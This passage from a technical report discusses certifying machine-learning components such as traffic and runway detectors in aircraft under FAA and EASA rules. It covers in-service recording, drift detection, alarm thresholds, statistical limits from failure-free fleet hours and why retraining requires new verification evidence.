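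### Recognition across the Atlantic

Under a bilateral safety agreement, the FAA and the EU can rely on each other's certification findings. This works well when both accept the same standard. If a manufacturer has followed DO-178C, for example, the second authority does not have to work out what the first meant by adequate software testing. Learned components have no such common standard yet, so an applicant may have to make two separate cases, one based on EASA's objectives and the other on the FAA's six characteristics.

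Much of the evidence, including the datasets and most test results, would serve for both authorities. The arguments would differ, and either could ask for something the other had not. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the duplicated work could make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft. All three work for manufacturers that would bear the cost, so they have an interest in a single process, but the concern is plausible for a small company such as Daedalean.

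They recommend adopting the joint standard quickly. Until then, they suggest that the authorities agree on issue papers and special conditions, and run certification projects together. PilotEye is already close to such a project. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the authorities also agreed to harmonise how they approve advanced technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight decks. Senior managers are to review progress regularly. As reported, the agreement contains no common method for learned components.

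Disagreement between the authorities would create more work for the manufacturer of a learned component than for the manufacturer of conventional software. If one authority wants a warning to sound half a second earlier, programmers can often change that part of a conventional program and leave the rest alone. But if one authority finds that a learned detector misses white gliders against cloud and asks for more training data, retraining may alter weights throughout the network. The manufacturer would then have to repeat tests that the old network had already passed for the other authority, or maintain two networks, one for Europe and one for the United States.

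## What must be shown after entry into service and after retraining?

An approval covers future flights, possibly over decades, but the evidence for it comes from earlier flights, simulations and proofs. That evidence remains valid only if later operations resemble the conditions it was based on. The mix of weather and airports has to stay roughly the same, cameras must not age faster than expected, and pilots have to use the component as they did in the trials.

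The FAA and EASA both expect developers to consider a component's future operating conditions before it enters service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that the developer must account for the conditions a component will meet throughout its life. EASA's data requirements include timeliness, meaning confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use. Developers cannot collect images from future years, so they can only argue in advance that their data will still apply, and later check that argument against recordings from the fleet.

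### What to record and who labels it

EASA gives three uses for recorded data: continuous safety assessment, the applicant's own performance tracking, and accident or incident investigations. Under Objective DA-02 in Issue 02, applicants must include recording in the component's requirements from the start.

Collision avoidance needs little storage, and analysts on the ground can look up the right advisory in the table. Records of how the pilot responded and how the intruder moved are more informative, because the table depends on assumptions about both.

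A camera system produces far more data. Suppose a fleet of 500 aircraft flies 300,000 hours a year, 600 per aircraft, with a traffic detector that processes 30 images per second. At one megabyte per image, the fleet would generate about 32 million gigabytes a year, so the developers have to choose what to keep. Keeping only the images in which the detector reported an aircraft or the on-board monitor raised an alarm would discard every aircraft that the detector missed without an alarm, so they also need a random sample. Sampling one image per minute would give 18 million images a year. Each image kept needs a record of the network version, its output, the time, and the position and attitude of the aircraft carrying the camera.

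At ten seconds per image, labelling the sample would take 50,000 hours, a year's work for about 30 people. The developer has the expertise but also an interest in finding few errors. An outside contractor would be more independent, and the authority could have a random subset relabelled. Labellers should not see the network's output first, because they could overlook objects that the network missed.

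### Finding the misses that nobody noticed

Other records can reveal many missed aircraft. Ground stations record the positions that aircraft broadcast by transponder, so analysts can calculate where each aircraft should have appeared in the camera image and check whether the detector reported it. This can't find gliders that lack transponders, though PilotEye is also meant to detect them. Analysts can also trace a detected aircraft back through the recording to see how long it had been visible, which reveals late detections but not complete misses. For a runway detector, analysts can calculate the runway's expected outline in every frame from its surveyed corners and an accurate record of the aircraft's position and attitude.

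Combining two methods can give an estimate of how many misses neither found. Suppose the transponder comparison finds 40 misses in a set of flights, human reviewers find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The transponder comparison found two thirds of the misses that the reviewers found. If it also found two thirds of all misses, there were 60 in total. The two methods found 50 of them, so ten remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to overlook the same cases, such as a distant white glider against cloud.

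### Changed inputs and changed answers

Drift is a gradual departure from the training data. It can change how often each input *x* occurs, written *P*(*x*), or which answer *y* is right for a given input, written *P*(*y*|*x*).

| Event | Inputs | Right answer for the same input |
|---|---|---|
| A fleet's first winter in Norway | New, with snow on the ground | Unchanged |
| A replacement camera with different colours | New | Unchanged |
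| More evening flights towards the sun | Familiar, in new proportions | Unchanged |
| More efficient rotor blades on a helicopter whose weight a network estimates | Almost unchanged | Changed, because the same engine power now lifts more |
| A revised collision-avoidance standard | Unchanged | Changed for some encounters |

Analysts can detect changed inputs without labels by comparing recorded data with the training data. But a difference does not show that performance has fallen, since the detector may, for example, work well over snow. If only the proportion of approaches in each condition changes, developers can recalculate the overall failure rate from the rates for each condition. For the runway detector that often fails in low sun, doubling the share of low-sun approaches from 10 to 20 per cent would raise the overall failure rate from 2.1 to 4.1 per cent.

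The relation between inputs and correct answers can change in ways that the inputs may not show. After the blade change, every sensor reading could look normal while every weight estimate was too low. The operator would have to weigh some helicopters to detect the error.

The remedies also differ. After the first winter, developers can add snow images to the training data and keep all the old images. After the blade change, the old recordings give the wrong weights for modified helicopters, so training on them unchanged would preserve the error. New blades and new standards need approval anyway, so an authority could require a review of the learned component each time.

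### How large a drop should trigger action?

In its paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they detect and manage degraded performance and data drift after deployment, but it gives no thresholds.

A monthly limit on missed detections could reveal a large rise in the miss rate quickly but take months to reveal a small one. If a traffic detector normally misses 1 per cent of aircraft, it should miss about 100 in 10,000 independent, labelled encounters each month, with a standard deviation of about 10. An alarm set to trigger above 130 misses would produce a false alarm about once in 50 years. If the miss rate doubled, the alarm would almost certainly trigger in the first month. If the rate rose to 1.2 per cent, the alarm would trigger in only about one month in six, so the change could go unnoticed for half a year.

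The total number of misses can also hide a serious problem in one condition. If 100 of the encounters take place in low sun and the miss rate there jumps from 1 to 10 per cent, low-sun misses rise from one to ten, but the total rises only from 100 to 109. Developers should therefore track each condition separately, although this brings more false alarms. If they track 50 conditions and each produces a false alarm every 50 years, they will get about one a year.

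The safety assessment determines which statistically detectable changes matter. If it allows a miss rate of 1.5 per cent, developers need to act well before the monthly count of misses reaches 150, because labelling takes time and developing a new network takes much longer. Meanwhile, the operator can stop using the component in the affected conditions. A near collision after a missed detection calls for an investigation whatever the monthly count.

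### What a failure-free year supports

If the fleet of 500 aircraft reports no dangerous misses in its first 3 × 10⁵ hours, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵ per hour, the accepted rate for a major failure condition.

But this assumes that someone notices every failure. A detector may miss an aircraft that the pilot sees anyway, or the two aircraft may pass without either crew knowing. If people notice only a share *d* of the failures, the limit becomes

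*p* ≤ 3 / (*nd*).

| Situation during the failure-free year | Upper limit on the failure rate, per hour |
|---|---|
| One network all year, every failure noticed | 10⁻⁵ |
| One network all year, one failure in ten noticed | 10⁻⁴ |
| One network all year, one failure in 100 noticed | 10⁻³ |
| A new network every month, every failure noticed | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for each network |
| A different network in each aircraft, every failure noticed | 5 × 10⁻³ for each aircraft |

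If nobody knows *d*, the absence of reports sets no limit. Any claim based on fleet hours therefore depends on the searches for unnoticed misses.

The result also applies only to the conditions in which the fleet flew. If most of the aircraft spent the year in Florida, the result would provide little evidence about winter in Norway, and all 500 copies of the network would share any weakness in snow. Most flight hours don't test the detector. With one relevant encounter every ten hours, the fleet would have 30,000 encounters in the year, enough to support a miss rate of at most one in 10,000.

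### Why retraining reopens the old evidence

When programmers correct one module of conventional software, they analyse which other parts the change can affect. They can keep much of the earlier evidence for the unaffected parts. This approach fails for a retrained network because all inputs share its weights, so retraining can change the output for any input.

A detector with only two weights shows how this happens. It multiplies the brightness of the stripes in an image by 0.5 and the strength of the edges by 0.5, adds the results and reports a runway if the score is at least 0.5. A road with bright stripes (1.0) and weak edges (0.2) scores 0.6, which is a false detection. To correct it, the developers add the road to the training data with a target score of 0. One training step reduces each weight by 0.2 × the error × the corresponding input:

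- stripe weight: 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.38
- edge weight: 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.476

After the developers added a single image of a road, the road scores 0.475 and the detector correctly rejects it. But a runway with worn stripes (0.4) and strong edges (0.7), which used to score 0.55, now scores 0.485, so the detector wrongly rejects that too.

In practice, developers also train on the old images, which counteracts such losses but does not rule them out. The new network would probably differ from the old one even if they added no new data, since five networks that Christensen and colleagues trained with identical data and settings made different numbers of errors.

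Developers can correct HCAS at a single grid point by adding an entry to the Safety Net's lookup table. This doesn't change any other answer, so the conventional argument still holds for the networks. If developers retrain the networks, they have to compare them with the table again at every grid point, which takes less than an hour. A team that retrains a runway detector might need months of new flights.

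### Full re-verification, regression tests and advance plans

Full re-verification repeats every test and analysis on the new version. It works however the old and new networks are related, but it requires fresh test data if developers have trained on failures from the test set. Developers can likewise use a miss recorded in service to train the next network or to test it, but not both.

Regression testing compares the new network with the old one on a fixed set of inputs. Developers should count new errors separately. If the old network was wrong on 100 of 10,000 images and the new one is wrong on 80, retraining may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40 others. Even if a test on 10,000 independent images finds no new errors, it shows only that their rate is probably below about three in 10,000. Retraining meant to remove a rarer error could therefore still introduce more errors than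 it removes.

Developers can extend the comparison to the fleet's recordings without labelling them all. The new network can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement.

If the networks disagree on 0.5 per cent of the 18 million sampled images, people need to label only 90,000, which takes about 250 hours. This comparison cannot find errors that both networks make, so the strength of regression testing is limited by the evidence for the old version.

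In a change plan approved in advance, the applicant and the authority agree on which changes are allowed, how the developer will test them and which results are acceptable. The plan might permit images from additional airports but not a new network architecture. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices. These plans reduce negotiation, but each version still needs evidence, and a plan can cover only foreseen kinds of change.

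The FAA lets designers use recordings from service for further training, but requires safety assurance for each new version. It acknowledges that this limits how often they can update a network. It also wants future assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions. That wording could allow regression testing or an advance plan, but it does not approve either as a substitute for full re-verification. EASA's Issue 02 likewise calls for strict version control, so that only tested and approved models enter service. It allows developers to automate much of the building and testing, but models still need approval. For now, applicants should expect to present evidence for every version.

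### Fixed models and continuing learning

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both authorities will at first focus on models that developers fix before use. EASA's proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning, which can also produce a fixed model, because developers can train it by trial and error in a simulator and then fix the weights.

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, because the two need different kinds of assurance. The FAA can assess a learned network before use and then monitor it under the aircraft's continued operational safety programme, which deals with problems found in service. A learning system produces new versions during operation, and no one can qualify each of them beforehand, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process.

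Assuring a system that keeps learning in flight is much harder than assuring one fixed network. The system could learn from an unusual or wrong example and become less safe than the version the authority approved. In flight, it also lacks the labels that developers use in training. If a traffic detector treated its own outputs as correct, it would train on every glider it missed as an example of empty sky.

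Continuing learning also makes it harder to pool evidence across a fleet. If each of 500 aircraft adapts its own network, one aircraft's hours provide little evidence about another's, and 600 failure-free hours on one aircraft support only the 5 × 10⁻³ figure in the table. Even this is optimistic, because the network keeps changing during those hours. The FAA says that such systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or repeated certification, and treats them as a research topic.

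### What practitioners say is missing

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, combines a review of standards and literature with six semi-structured interviews. The participants, recruited through professional networks and selected for their knowledge of the field, were a military avionics engineer, a certification specialist, a system safety practitioner, a project manager, an academic researcher and a machine-learning engineer. They had roughly 8 to 25 years of experience.

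The participants agreed that learned components need continuous monitoring and criticised the lack of oversight after deployment. One proposed a permanent "assurance auditor". Another recommended starting with systems that stop learning before deployment, before attempting ones that keep learning in service.

This agreement is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The six participants were recruited through professional networks and may share a point of view, and none of those listed was a regulator. The interviews were also designed to extend themes already identified in the study, and the interview guide included a question about what challenges exist in assuring safety across the life cycle, which encourages people to name some. "Absence" is also too strong, because the FAA includes learned components in its existing programme for aircraft in service and EASA requires applicants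 to plan for recording.

The paper proposes monitoring at three levels: the component, the system with its human users, and the aircraft, where analysts can also look for trends across a fleet. The results could lead to retraining, a design change or a report to the authority. The proposal is conceptual, sets no thresholds and has not been tried in a pilot project. The paper contains no in-service performance data.

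A certified traffic detector could supply such data. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, thought one might be certified early in 2026, with its safety assessed continuously once in service. EASA's September paper lists no such certificate.
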